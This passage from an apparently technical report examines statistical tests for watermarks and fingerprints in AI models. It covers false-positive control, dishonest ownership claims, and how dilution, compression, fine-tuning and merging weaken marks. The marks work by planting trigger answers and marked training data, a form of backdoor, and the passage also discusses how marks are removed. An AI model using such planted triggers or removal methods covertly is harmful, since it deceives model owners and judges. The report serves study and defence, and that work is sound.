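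Without the step that removes the directions common to unmarked models, the false-positive rate depended heavily on the key. The typical key flagged no combinations, while the key at the 95th percentile flagged 38 to 44 percent of them. With that step, the median key flagged 4.3 percent, one key in ten flagged about 10 percent or more, and the worst flagged 23 to 26 percent, depending on the version of the mark.

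Chang and colleagues compare the worst keys with a threshold of 13.5 percent. If all 1,000 keys were equally good, the highest rate among them would exceed this threshold by chance only one time in twenty. The calculation treats the 129 combinations of model and temperature as independent. If each model's result were the same at all three temperatures, there would be only 43 independent results, and the threshold would be about 21 percent. Much of the remaining spread among keys may therefore be due to the small number of models.

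### Screening keys before use

An owner can test each candidate key on a few unmarked models and discard any key that flags them. Because the models resemble one another, testing a handful would probably have revealed TwinMark's bad key.

A key that passes such a screen is no longer a random draw from all possible keys, so the original proof does not apply directly. If a share s of keys passes, the false-positive rate is at most α/s, because in the worst case every key that would flag the suspect passes. A screen that rejects half the keys could therefore double the rate. In practice, screening should usually lower the rate, because a key that flags one unmarked model tends to flag others.

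The test becomes exact again if the tester compares the real key with decoys that have passed the same screen. Karim and colleagues do something similar. Their program generates five candidates for one component of the key and keeps the one with the best mathematical properties, without using any model. They repeat this selection for each of the 1,999 unused keys they compare with the real one. The comparison gave the same verdict as their formulas for all 60 models in the main experiment, half of which were watermarked.

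### Many suspects, keys and scores

An owner who tests 200 unmarked suspects at α = 0.001 has up to a 20 percent chance of making at least one false accusation. The Bonferroni correction, which also applies to the three keyless tests, divides the permitted overall rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation to at most 5 percent, the owner would test each suspect at 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This works even if the tests depend on one another, because the probability of at least one event happening is never more than the sum of the events' probabilities. A test that ranks keys would need at least 3,999 decoys to reach a level of 0.00025.

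The same correction applies if the owner tries several keys, scores or sets of questions on one suspect. The number of tests must include those with negative results. A judge who sees only the positive result cannot make the correction, and should ask for a list of planned tests dated before the first query.

Karim and colleagues compute two scores from each of two kinds of output, and divide α by four when they have access to both kinds. This reduces power somewhat. In one experiment they detected two of ten students from one kind of output alone, but only one when they corrected for all four tests.

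An alternative to the Bonferroni correction avoids dividing the significance threshold by four. The tester takes the strongest of the four results for the real key and for each unused key, then ranks the real key's strongest result among the others. Because every key is represented by its best of four results, the rank already accounts for the choice. This method loses less power than the Bonferroni correction if the four scores tend to rise and fall together.

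### Stopping when the result is significant

A tester can also repeat a test without noticing, by checking the p-value as the answers come in. Suppose the tester in the twenty-question test declares a watermark if there are at least fifteen agreements. If there are fewer, the tester asks another twenty questions and declares a watermark if there are at least 26 agreements out of 40. The false-positive rates of these two rules are 2.1 and 4.0 percent separately, but 5.1 percent together, which is above the permitted 5 percent.

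The excess grows with the number of checks. If a normally distributed score is tested at the 2.5 percent level after each of ten equal batches, the overall false-positive rate is nearly 10 percent. A tester who tosses a fair coin indefinitely and checks after every toss is certain to get a significant result eventually.

A tester who ranks the keys after every batch and stops as soon as the real one comes first raises the false-positive rate above the stated one. Chang and colleagues write that WM-Basin needs no stopping rule, because the share of students detected rose steadily as they increased the number of answers from 5 to 1,878. This shows that extra text does not reduce power, but it does not justify stopping at the first favorable ranking. In the same experiment, the detection rate for token scoring peaked within about the first half-million tokens and then declined, so a tester might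 be tempted to report the result from whichever point looked best.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of queries in advance. The number need not be very large, because about 600,000 tokens were enough for WM-Basin to detect every student at the 1 percent level when the mark depended on one or two preceding tokens.

A tester who wants to be free to stop at any time can use a test based on betting. For a green-list mark, the tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each scored token, the tester multiplies the stake by θ/γ if the token is green and by (1 − θ)/(1 − γ) if it is not, where γ is the green share of the vocabulary and θ is a guess, made beforehand, at the green share in a marked model's text. For an unmarked model the average multiplier is

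γ × θ/γ + (1 − γ) × (1 − θ)/(1 − γ) = θ + (1 − θ) = 1,

so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games, implies that the stake has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore look after every token and declare a mark as soon as the stake reaches 1/α.

With γ = 0.25 and θ = 0.3, each green token multiplies the stake by 1.2 and every other token multiplies it by 0.933. If 30 percent of the suspect's tokens are green, the stake typically reaches 100,000 after about 1,800 tokens. A fixed-length test at the same α, one in 100,000, needs about 1,450 tokens for an even chance of detection. The tester must still leave out repeated and copied tokens, because counting them makes the game unfair.

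### Accusers who choose the evidence

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied dishonest ownership claims in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. Image classifiers share many of their mistakes, so an accuser can prepare pictures that classifiers in general will mislabel in a particular way, and register those pictures and wrong labels as the key. An unmarked model with no link to the accuser will then match the key. Its answers are not independent of the key, because the accuser fitted the key to mistakes that many models share.

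Liu and colleagues tried this on six schemes, including Adi and colleagues' triggers. The accuser registered 100 pictures, and the strictest of three thresholds came from models that were actual copies. The matches for Adi and colleagues' scheme were as follows:

| Suspect, trained independently of the accuser's model | Matches | Strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 48% |
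| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 32% |
| Amazon's Rekognition service, on faces | 68.4% | 59% |

The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the model they claim. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75 percent accuracy was enough to claim ownership of one with 86 percent accuracy under the middle threshold in all six schemes.

A dated commitment to the key does not prevent this. It stops an owner from fitting a key to an existing suspect model, and it helps settle which of two owners marked a model first. But Liu and colleagues' accuser knows nothing about the suspect and can commit to the key before anyone trains that model. An accuser could also find a bad key by trying a few hundred on public models, commit to the one that flags the most, and wait for a new model to accuse.

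An accuser who can still change the pictures can make a false claim even if the labels are calculated from a secret key. The DAWN scheme uses the key to calculate a wrong label for each picture, and a judge can repeat the calculation. The accuser calculates the labels first and then alters the pictures until other models give those labels. DAWN ignores small alterations so that a thief cannot spot marked answers by sending near-identical pictures. More than 88 percent of the altered pictures therefore kept their labels, and the accuser can discard the rest. On CIFAR-10, an independent classifier matched 69.3 percent of the labels, which is above the middle threshold of 38.5 percent but below the strictest one of 76 percent. However, Liu and colleagues write that false claims beat the strictest threshold for every scheme except one, which is not DAWN.

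Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, found a similar weakness in methods that identify a model by its natural behaviour, without a mark. The accuser registers unusually easy pictures, which any competent classifier will label correctly and with confidence. With one such method, ModelDiff, this reduced the distance between the accuser's model and unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093 on one dataset, which was below the average distance of 0.108 for real copies. With another method, Zest, unrelated models also moved closer but remained farther away than real copies.

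Shao and colleagues propose that the owner first choose a target pattern of +1s and −1s, then alter the test pictures until its own model's outputs produce that pattern. The tester measures how closely the suspect model's outputs match the pattern. In their experiments, this method stopped every false claim and flagged no independent model. But the binomial proof does not apply, because the owner alters the pictures after fixing the target, as the accuser does with DAWN. Confidence in the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

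A proof that also covers dishonest owners requires the random draw to come after the choice of pictures:

1. The owner commits to the pictures and to a secret random number.
2. The judge, or a public source such as a lottery, supplies a second random number.
3. A hash of the two numbers determines the label of each picture.
4. The owner trains the model on these labels.

The owner cannot fit the pictures to the labels because the labels do not exist yet, and the judge needs the owner's number to work them out. An owner could still register many keys and use whichever one later flags a rival, so the judge should count every registered key as a test and apply the Bonferroni correction.

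Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which the judge chooses the pictures and labels. This would involve the judge with every marked model, even those never disputed, and it does not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the judge test each claim on independently trained models and reject it if all of them are flagged. An accuser might learn to avoid flagging those models by studying them, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims.

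The holder of a suspect model can partly defend itself by training the model to resist altered pictures. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 percent, still above the middle threshold of 29 percent for Adi and colleagues' scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 percent.

### How many accusations are correct?

In the earlier survey of 1,000 models, false accusations outnumbered true ones because few models were marked. A test whose real false-positive rate exceeds the stated one makes this worse. Suppose now that 5 of the 1,000 models carry the mark and the test has a power of 0.8. The table shows the expected numbers of true and false accusations in two cases. In the first, the stated level is correct. In the second, the test has the same flaw as STAMP without clipping, with scores spread 1.64 times as widely as the test assumes.

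| Stated level | True accusations | False accusations, level correct | Share of accusations correct | False accusations, flawed test | Share of accusations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 10 | 29% | 78 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 30 | 12% |

The flaw inflates the false-positive rate by a larger factor at stricter significance levels. It roughly triples the rate at a nominal 5 percent, but multiplies it by about eight at 1 percent and about thirty at 0.1 percent. Checking a test at the 5 percent level can therefore make it look much safer than it will be at the levels a judge is likely to require.

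The numbers of false accusations in the table are also averages over keys. An owner who uses one key for every test will often make no false accusations, but with a key as bad as TwinMark's worst, they would falsely accuse about 600 of the 995 unmarked models.

Other evidence can help more than a stricter significance level. If account records first narrow the 1,000 models to ten that include all five marked ones, a correctly calibrated test at the 0.01 level will still produce about 4 true accusations, with a 5 percent chance of any false ones.

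## How do changes to the suspect model affect power?

The survey of 1,000 models assumed a power of 0.8, but actual power depends on how the holder has changed the suspect model since it acquired the watermark. Further training, compression and merging with another model can each weaken the watermark.

The same changes do not put unmarked models at greater risk of a false positive if the test relies on a random key. If a developer prunes or fine-tunes an unmarked model without any influence from the key, the result is another unmarked model, and the proofs cover every unmarked model.

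Because the bound is an average over keys, a change can still push an unmarked model over the threshold by chance. When Karim and colleagues altered 100 unmarked student classifiers, their TwinMark test wrongly flagged one. At their significance level of 0.001, the chance of at least one false flag among 100 models can be as high as 10 percent.

Thresholds set from reference models lack this protection, because fine-tuning can give an unmarked model the behavior the test measures, as with the tutoring model in the PROSE example.

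### A power calculation

Suppose an owner teaches a classifier 50 triggers, each with a label drawn at random from ten. The test declares a mark if the suspect matches at least 11 labels, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.94 percent. If later changes leave the suspect with a match rate of r, and the triggers survive or fail independently, the power is

the sum, for i from 11 to 50, of C(50, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)⁵⁰⁻ⁱ.

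The test's power is about 0.92 when the suspect's match rate r is 0.3, 0.42 when r is 0.2, and 0.01 when r is 0.1, which is the match rate of an unmarked model. Most of the mark is already gone at r = 0.3. If the suspect answers at random on the triggers it has lost, it retains only about 22 percent of all the triggers at r = 0.3 and 11 percent at r = 0.2.

More triggers can compensate for a weaker mark. The table keeps the false-positive rate just below 1 percent.

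| Triggers | Matches needed | Power at r = 0.3 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 31 | above 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 124 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

If a change to the suspect model halves the excess of r over the chance rate of 0.1, the test needs about four times as many triggers to keep roughly the same power. For example, the power is 0.42 with 50 triggers and r = 0.2, and 0.45 with 200 triggers and r = 0.15.

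The owner has to choose the number of triggers before releasing the model. Triggers invented later are useless because the model never learned them, and repeating the old ones adds little if the model keeps giving the same answers. The drawback of starting with thousands is that the model must memorise a label for each one.

### Dilution and edits in the training data

If the suspect's holder mixes marked data with other text before training, the mark can weaken. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang measured this effect on their test, which checks whether secret word pairs occur together unusually often in the suspect's text. They mixed 1,000 marked school science questions from ARC-Challenge with 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 research paper abstracts. The table gives the median p-value over five keys.

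| Model | Only marked data | 3.3% of tokens marked | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

At α = 0.05, the median result is significant for all four models when 3.3 percent of the tokens are marked, but only for the two larger models at 0.7 percent. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang suggest that larger models retain weak statistical patterns better. At α = 0.001, the median result is significant in only three of the twelve diluted cases, all for the larger models. With only five keys, chance can also affect the results considerably, which may explain why Llama 3 8B has a smaller p-value at 3.3 percent than with no dilution.

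The choice of abstracts may have helped the test, because the tester asks the suspect to write a question and the marked data were the only exam questions in the mixture. If the holder had added 50,000 unmarked exam questions instead, the suspect would have had many other examples to imitate.

To evaluate WM-Basin, their test for distilled models, Chang and colleagues trained each student on 1,900 of the teacher's solutions and varied the share that was marked. A lower share therefore also meant less marked text in total. The mark depended on three preceding tokens. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, WM-Basin detected more than 90 percent of students once the share reached 75 percent, but did no better than chance when the share was 10 percent or less. Its failure at low shares is a serious limitation if developers usually mix harvested answers with data from elsewhere.

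Detection also depends on how the student is trained. Chang and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. The rank sets the size of these matrices. WM-Basin detected 16 percent of students at rank 16 and all of them at rank 512. After one pass over the data, the detection rate was 78 percent.

Power also depends on the teacher's sampling temperature. At a low temperature, the teacher nearly always picks its most probable token, so the key has less influence on the text. When Chang and colleagues lowered the teacher's temperature from 1 to 0.5, WM-Basin's detection rate fell from 99 to 51 percent, and token scoring's fell from 9 to 2 percent. WM-Basin still detected every student when the watermark depended on only one preceding token.

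Routine editing can also damage watermarked text. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang deleted words at random, replaced words with synonyms or inserted emoji, and then trained Llama 3 8B on the edited text. The edit rate was 20 percent for two benchmarks and 30 percent for ARC-Easy. They compared their own test with reading mode, which needs the suspect model's next-token predictions.

| Benchmark | Test | No edits | Deletion | Synonyms | Emoji |
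|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Word pairs | 0.00002 | 0.008 | 0.0007 | 0.030 |
| | Reading mode | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.054 |
| ARC-Challenge | Word pairs | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.005 |
| | Reading mode | 10⁻⁸ | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| ARC-Easy | Word pairs | 0.000005 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | Reading mode | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.059 | 0.0008 | 0.019 |

Reading mode has much stronger evidence on the unedited text but loses more of it to editing, because a green list depends on the exact tokens just before a position. If an editor deletes each word with probability 0.2, three neighbouring words all survive about 51 percent of the time. A word pair, which needs only its two words to remain anywhere in the question, survives 64 percent of the time.

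These figures come from a single key, and each figure for edited text is the mean of five p-values. A mean can hide wide variation. For example, four p-values of 0.001 and one of 0.15 average about 0.03.

### Compression

Developers compress models by storing each parameter in fewer bits or by pruning, which sets the smallest parameters to zero. Chang and colleagues compressed 100 student models in six ways and had each compressed model generate new answers. The table shows the results for a watermark that depends on the three preceding tokens.

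| Compression | Accuracy on school mathematics | WM-Basin detection at 5% / 1% / 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 100% / 95% / 80% |
| 8 bits per parameter | 70.0% | 100% / 99% / 85% |
| 10% pruned | 77.3% | 99% / 94% / 77% |
| 20% pruned | 57.6% | 91% / 82% / 49% |
| 4 bits, NF4 format | 41.2% | 95% / 79% / 40% |
| 4 bits, evenly spaced values | 45.4% | 46% / 25% / 10% |
| 30% pruned | 28.9% | 49% / 26% / 7% |

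Detection dropped substantially only when the model became much worse. Chang and colleagues call a model usable if it keeps at least 90 percent of its original accuracy, and only 8-bit storage and 10 percent pruning met that standard. Many services run 4-bit models that work well, but the experiment does not show whether the watermark survives 4-bit compression that leaves the model usable.

Karim and colleagues found a similar pattern for TwinMark's mark in ten image classifiers. The test detected the mark in all ten after 8-bit storage, which did not reduce accuracy, and after 4-bit storage, which reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points. It also detected the mark in all ten after 50 percent pruning and after ten further passes of training.

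### Further training

Further training can hide a mark without making the model worse. Chang and colleagues continued training their students on unmarked data, some with new worked examples and others with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. The table gives detection rates at a 1 percent false-positive rate, again with three preceding tokens. In the last column, the tester runs reading mode on the marked text the student originally learned from.

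| Further training | Change in school mathematics accuracy | WM-Basin | Token scoring | Reading mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of code and science | +2.4 points | 1% | 3% | 95% |
| Mathematics in eight languages | +6.0 points | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| Reinforcement, school mathematics | +0.5 points | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement, logic puzzles | −0.2 points | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement, following instructions | −0.3 points | 100% | 0% | 100% |

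After the student models were trained on new examples, both text-only tests detected almost nothing, although the watermark was still in the parameters. The new training sets had only 1,900 and 1,206 examples. The training also made the students better at school mathematics, so a developer might well do it without intending to hide the watermark.

The results for reinforcement learning offer limited reassurance, because the runs barely changed the students' accuracy and each involved only 10 to 20 students. In one comparison, reinforcement learning on school mathematics moved the parameters about a hundredth as far as the training on code and science did. A developer who relies heavily on reinforcement learning would change the model much more than these runs did.

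Chang and colleagues relate a watermark's survival to how far a change moves the student along a "watermark direction", which they estimate by comparing students trained on marked and unmarked text from the same teacher. Their figures only partly support this. Pruning 20 percent of the parameters moved students about five times as far in that direction as the multilingual training did, yet WM-Basin detected 82 percent of students after pruning and only 4 percent after the training. Movement along this direction therefore cannot explain the loss of detection. They also suggest that further training changes the text a model writes but leaves the trace in its parameters, which fits the results better.

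Token scoring sometimes detected more students than WM-Basin, the other text-only test. With one preceding token, it detected 15 percent of students after training on code and science, compared with 1 percent for WM-Basin, and 34 percent after multilingual training, compared with 16 percent. A tester who expects further training could plan to run both tests and correct for running two.

### Fine-tuning and merging a copied model

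The same kinds of change can affect a copied model's mark, and so can merging, in which a developer combines the parameters of two models that share a common ancestor. If the merge is a weighted average that gives the marked model a weight of one fifth, only a fifth of the parameter change that introduced the mark remains. The mark survives if that is still enough to change the model's answers.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimPrint, a mark that can tolerate some lost answers. The owner picks 192 ordinary questions, each with two valid answers, then uses a secret seed to select about half of them and edits the model to give the other valid answer to those. With the seed, the owner can decode all 192 answers into an eight-character name and 16 check characters calculated from the name. An error-correcting code can recover the name if at most eight of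 the 24 characters are wrong or at most 16 are unreadable.

Hong and colleagues marked three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They recovered the name in every test after fine-tuning on three collections of instructions, pruning by 10 or 20 percent, and compression to 4 or 8 bits. They also recovered it after merges in which the marked model had half or a fifth of the weight. Three of the five older marks they tried succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in every merge.

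Requiring exact recovery of the name is much stricter than a judge needs. If the owner had tossed a coin for each question to choose which answer to teach, an unmarked model would match each taught answer with probability one half. Its chance of matching enough characters to recover the name would be about 2 × 10⁻³³. A test that counted matches would need only 126 out of 192 for a false-positive rate below one in 100,000. SimPrint's seed instead picks a balanced half of the questions, which makes little difference.

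How strongly the mark is embedded affects the power of a test that relies on recovery. When Hong and colleagues embedded the mark too weakly, the model matched about 140 answers and recovery failed. Recovery also failed when they embedded it too strongly, with about 174 matches. Counting matches would have easily detected the mark in both models.

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use invented facts as the mark. They wrote more than 300 short texts about two fictional families and trained a language model on them. The tester gives the suspect model the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation resembles the real second half, then does the same with control texts. KinGuard's "success rate" is the probability that a randomly chosen family text scores higher than a randomly chosen control text, so chance is 50 percent.

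| Model | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | ShareGPT | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 98% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 80% | 73% |

All three models scored 100 percent before this fine-tuning. The marked Llama 2 also stayed near 100 percent when Xu and colleagues merged it with a mathematics model by four methods.

These percentages are not detection rates at a stated false-positive rate, and they cannot be compared with the share of triggers that succeed in other schemes. An unmarked Llama 2 scored 55 percent, which Xu and colleagues consider indistinguishable from guessing. But with 300 texts of each kind, a standard rank test would give that score a p-value of about 0.02. The family texts may be slightly easier to continue than the controls. The 62 percent after fine-tuning on Dolly is therefore only seven points above the unmarked model's score.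 An owner could avoid this problem by writing several versions of each fact, training on one chosen at random and comparing it with the unused versions.

### Federated training

In federated training, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their changes. Suppose one participant in ten has marked data that raises a parameter by 1, while the others leave it unchanged. Averaging the changes raises the parameter by 0.1, so a trace of the mark remains, whereas taking the median gives a change of 0.

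Servers use robust aggregation rules, such as the median, to stop a faulty or malicious participant from spoiling the model. These rules also work against radioactivity because a mark in one participant's data, much like sabotage, pushes the model in a direction that the other participants do not share. A push that is small compared with the ordinary differences between participants can shift the median almost as much as it shifts the average, but a mark that faint is also hard to detect in the finished model. Marking many participants' data would help, since the push would no longer be unusual.

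### Changes in how a service runs the model

A service can change a model's answers without changing its parameters, for example through a system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before a user's question. In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues tested students with the system prompt used in their training. When they switched to a neutral prompt and rebuilt the detector to match, WM-Basin detected 95, 83 and 45 percent of students at the 5, 1 and 0.1 percent levels. With the original prompt, the rates for students of the same design were 100, 99 and 88 percent.

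The tester chose the prompt in both cases. A commercial service may add its own prompt, which the tester cannot see. Hong and colleagues tested SimPrint with six system prompts, including one that made the model talk like a pirate, and with reworded questions. They recovered the owner's name every time. KinGuard's score stayed at 100 percent when Xu and colleagues randomly deleted 5 or 10 percent of the characters in the test inputs.

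The service's sampling temperature can raise or lower the power of a trigger test. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the suspect gives the taught answer with probability 0.6 and one other answer with probability 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 the taught answer's probability rises to 0.69, and at zero the suspect always gives it. If the starting probabilities are swapped, the taught answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.31, and at zero the suspect never gives it. A tester who can see token probabilities avoids this problem, because a taught answer that is no longer the most probable may still be unusually probable.

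### A guarantee for small changes to the parameters

The results so far cover only the changes that researchers tried. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, prove that a mark in an image generator survives every change to the parameters up to a certain size. The tester, a trusted authority, needs a copy of the parameters, so this is not a black-box test.

The owner trains the generator so that its pictures look normal to people but fool a private classifier. A picture of a cat, for instance, may get the label "dog". The tester adds random noise to the suspect's parameters, generates pictures and records the share W that get the target label. With M draws of noise and N pictures for each, the test declares a mark if

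W − ζ > t × √( [W(1 − W) + ζ(1 − ζ)] / MN ),

where ζ is an upper limit on the same share for an unmarked reference generator, and t is the critical value of a t-test. With ten draws of noise, 100 pictures for each, ζ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, W must be above about 13.4 percent.

The noise makes a guarantee possible because it blurs the difference between two similar models. Suppose that noisy versions of the marked generator reach a given share of target labels with probability P. If someone then moves the parameters by a distance R, measured in units of the noise, that probability cannot fall below

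Φ( Φ⁻¹(P) − R ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For P = 0.99 and R = 1.48, the bound is 0.80. Qi and colleagues combine such bounds for several shares to get a lower limit on the average W. The certified radius is the largest R for which this limit stays above the test's threshold.

| Noise scale | Verification success rate | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.48 |
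| 1.2 | 93.8% | 1.68 |
| 1.4 | 84.7% | 1.43 |

The radius is in units of the noise at scale 1.0. More noise blurs larger changes but also makes the mark harder to detect, so the radius rises and then falls as noise increases. Qi and colleagues add more noise to the layers that fine-tuning usually changes most. With the same noise in every layer, the radius at scale 1.0 was only 0.81.

The radius limits the length of the change across all parameters together. If a change of 1.48 were spread evenly over a million parameters, each could move by only about 0.0015 times its noise level. Ordinary fine-tuning can easily exceed the radius, and beyond it the evidence that the watermark survives comes from experiments. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on each of four picture collections, the test detected at least 99.1 percent of cases at a nominal false-positive rate of one in a million. SleeperMark,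 an older watermark without any guarantee, achieved at least 98.4 percent.

The certificate covers missed marks and provides little assurance against false accusations. The limit ζ comes from an unmarked reference generator, and the private classifier could mislabel another unmarked generator's outputs more often. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a generator on cartoons might produce cats that the classifier labels as dogs, and drawing the target at random would not protect that developer from a false accusation.

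### From imitation error to certified bits

Distillation produces a new model (the student), so the distance between its parameters and the teacher's is not a useful measure. TwinMark's certificates instead depend on how closely the student imitates the teacher's outputs.

Karim and colleagues put TwinMark's 64 secret bits into two kinds of output. One is the features, a list of numbers that describes each picture and that some services sell directly. The other is the classifier's scores for the possible classes. A student model trained to copy either output should inherit the mark in that output.

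For the feature mark, the owner scales each picture's features to a vector u of length 1 and averages the products of all pairs of its entries over a fixed set of pictures. This gives a matrix Σ, the average of u uᵀ. The key supplies a matrix Wₖ for each bit k, and the score for that bit is

sₖ = trace(Wₖ Σ).

A positive score stands for +1 and a negative score for −1. The owner trains the teacher until the scores have the right signs, preferably by a clear margin. For the score mark, the key determines a pattern for each class, and the teacher adds that pattern to its scores whenever it predicts the class. The tester averages the suspect's scores over pictures of each class and combines the averages to recover the bits.

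In ten repetitions with images from 100 classes, the test detected every student model that imitated the marked output. On average, 3.4 percent of the bits were wrong for the feature mark and 11.1 percent for the score mark. When the tester looked for a mark in a kind of output the student had not imitated, about half the bits were wrong, as for an unmarked model. The owner therefore needs to mark every kind of output it serves. Neither mark applies to services that return only a label.

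A bit is certified if the student's imitation error is too small to flip the sign of the bit's score. Suppose the teacher's score for a bit is 0.10 on the correct side of zero. If the student's score can differ from the teacher's by at most 0.07, the bit must still be correct. If it can differ by 0.12, the bit may be correct but is not certified. The test needs 46 correct bits out of 64 at its significance level, so 46 certified bits guarantee detection.

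The number of certified bits depends heavily on the method used to bound the difference. Suppose the student's error changes a bit's score by +0.3 on one picture and −0.3 on another. The average change is zero, but a bound that adds up the sizes of the errors allows a change of 0.3. Karim and colleagues' main bound compares the averaged matrices, so such errors can cancel. Bounds calculated picture by picture certified no bits, while the main bound certified between 50 and 60 in each of the ten students that imitated features, which guaranteed detection in all ten.

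The bounds for the score mark also certified no bits, although the test detected all ten students. The actual changes in the scores were small enough to preserve 569 of the 640 bits, but the bounds don't account for errors cancelling between classes. A model can therefore still carry the mark when it has no certificate. When Karim and colleagues applied whitening, a standard rescaling of features, to the ten marked teachers, all ten lost their certificates, but the test still detected them.

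The certificates are also of limited use in a dispute, because calculating one requires the student's outputs on the test pictures, and a tester who has those can read the bits directly. A small error on the student's training pictures is not enough for a certificate, because the student may imitate the teacher less well on the test pictures. As Karim and colleagues acknowledge, a certificate explains why a mark survived in a particular student but does not guarantee that it will survive in another.

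### What a failed detection can mean

A failed detection may mean that the suspect is unmarked. It may also mean that the owner embedded the mark poorly, that the holder diluted the marked data, or that later training changed the suspect's text. The tester may have asked about the wrong subject, used an unsuitable prompt or applied a stricter detection rule than necessary. Someone may also have deliberately removed the mark, which works against many marks but often makes the model less accurate.

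When a test doesn't detect a mark, the tester can still report which match rates the result rules out. With 50 triggers and ten labels, for example, seven matches are too few to declare a mark, but they rule out a match rate above about 25 percent with 95 percent confidence. The suspect is therefore unlikely to be a lightly altered copy, but it could be a heavily altered one with a match rate of 15 or 20 percent.

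The lower a test's power, the less a negative result counts as evidence that the suspect is unmarked. Suppose other evidence puts the probability that the suspect is marked at 50 percent, and the test's false-positive rate is 1 percent. A negative result lowers that probability to 7 percent if the power was 0.92, and to 37 percent if it was 0.42. If the power was 0.04, as for WM-Basin after the multilingual training, the probability falls only to 49 percent.

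Before testing a suspect, the owner can estimate the test's power by running it on altered copies or students of the marked model. These should cover the changes the suspect's holder is likely to have made, including further training on unmarked examples. The estimate will still be a guess, because the owner rarely knows what the holder did.
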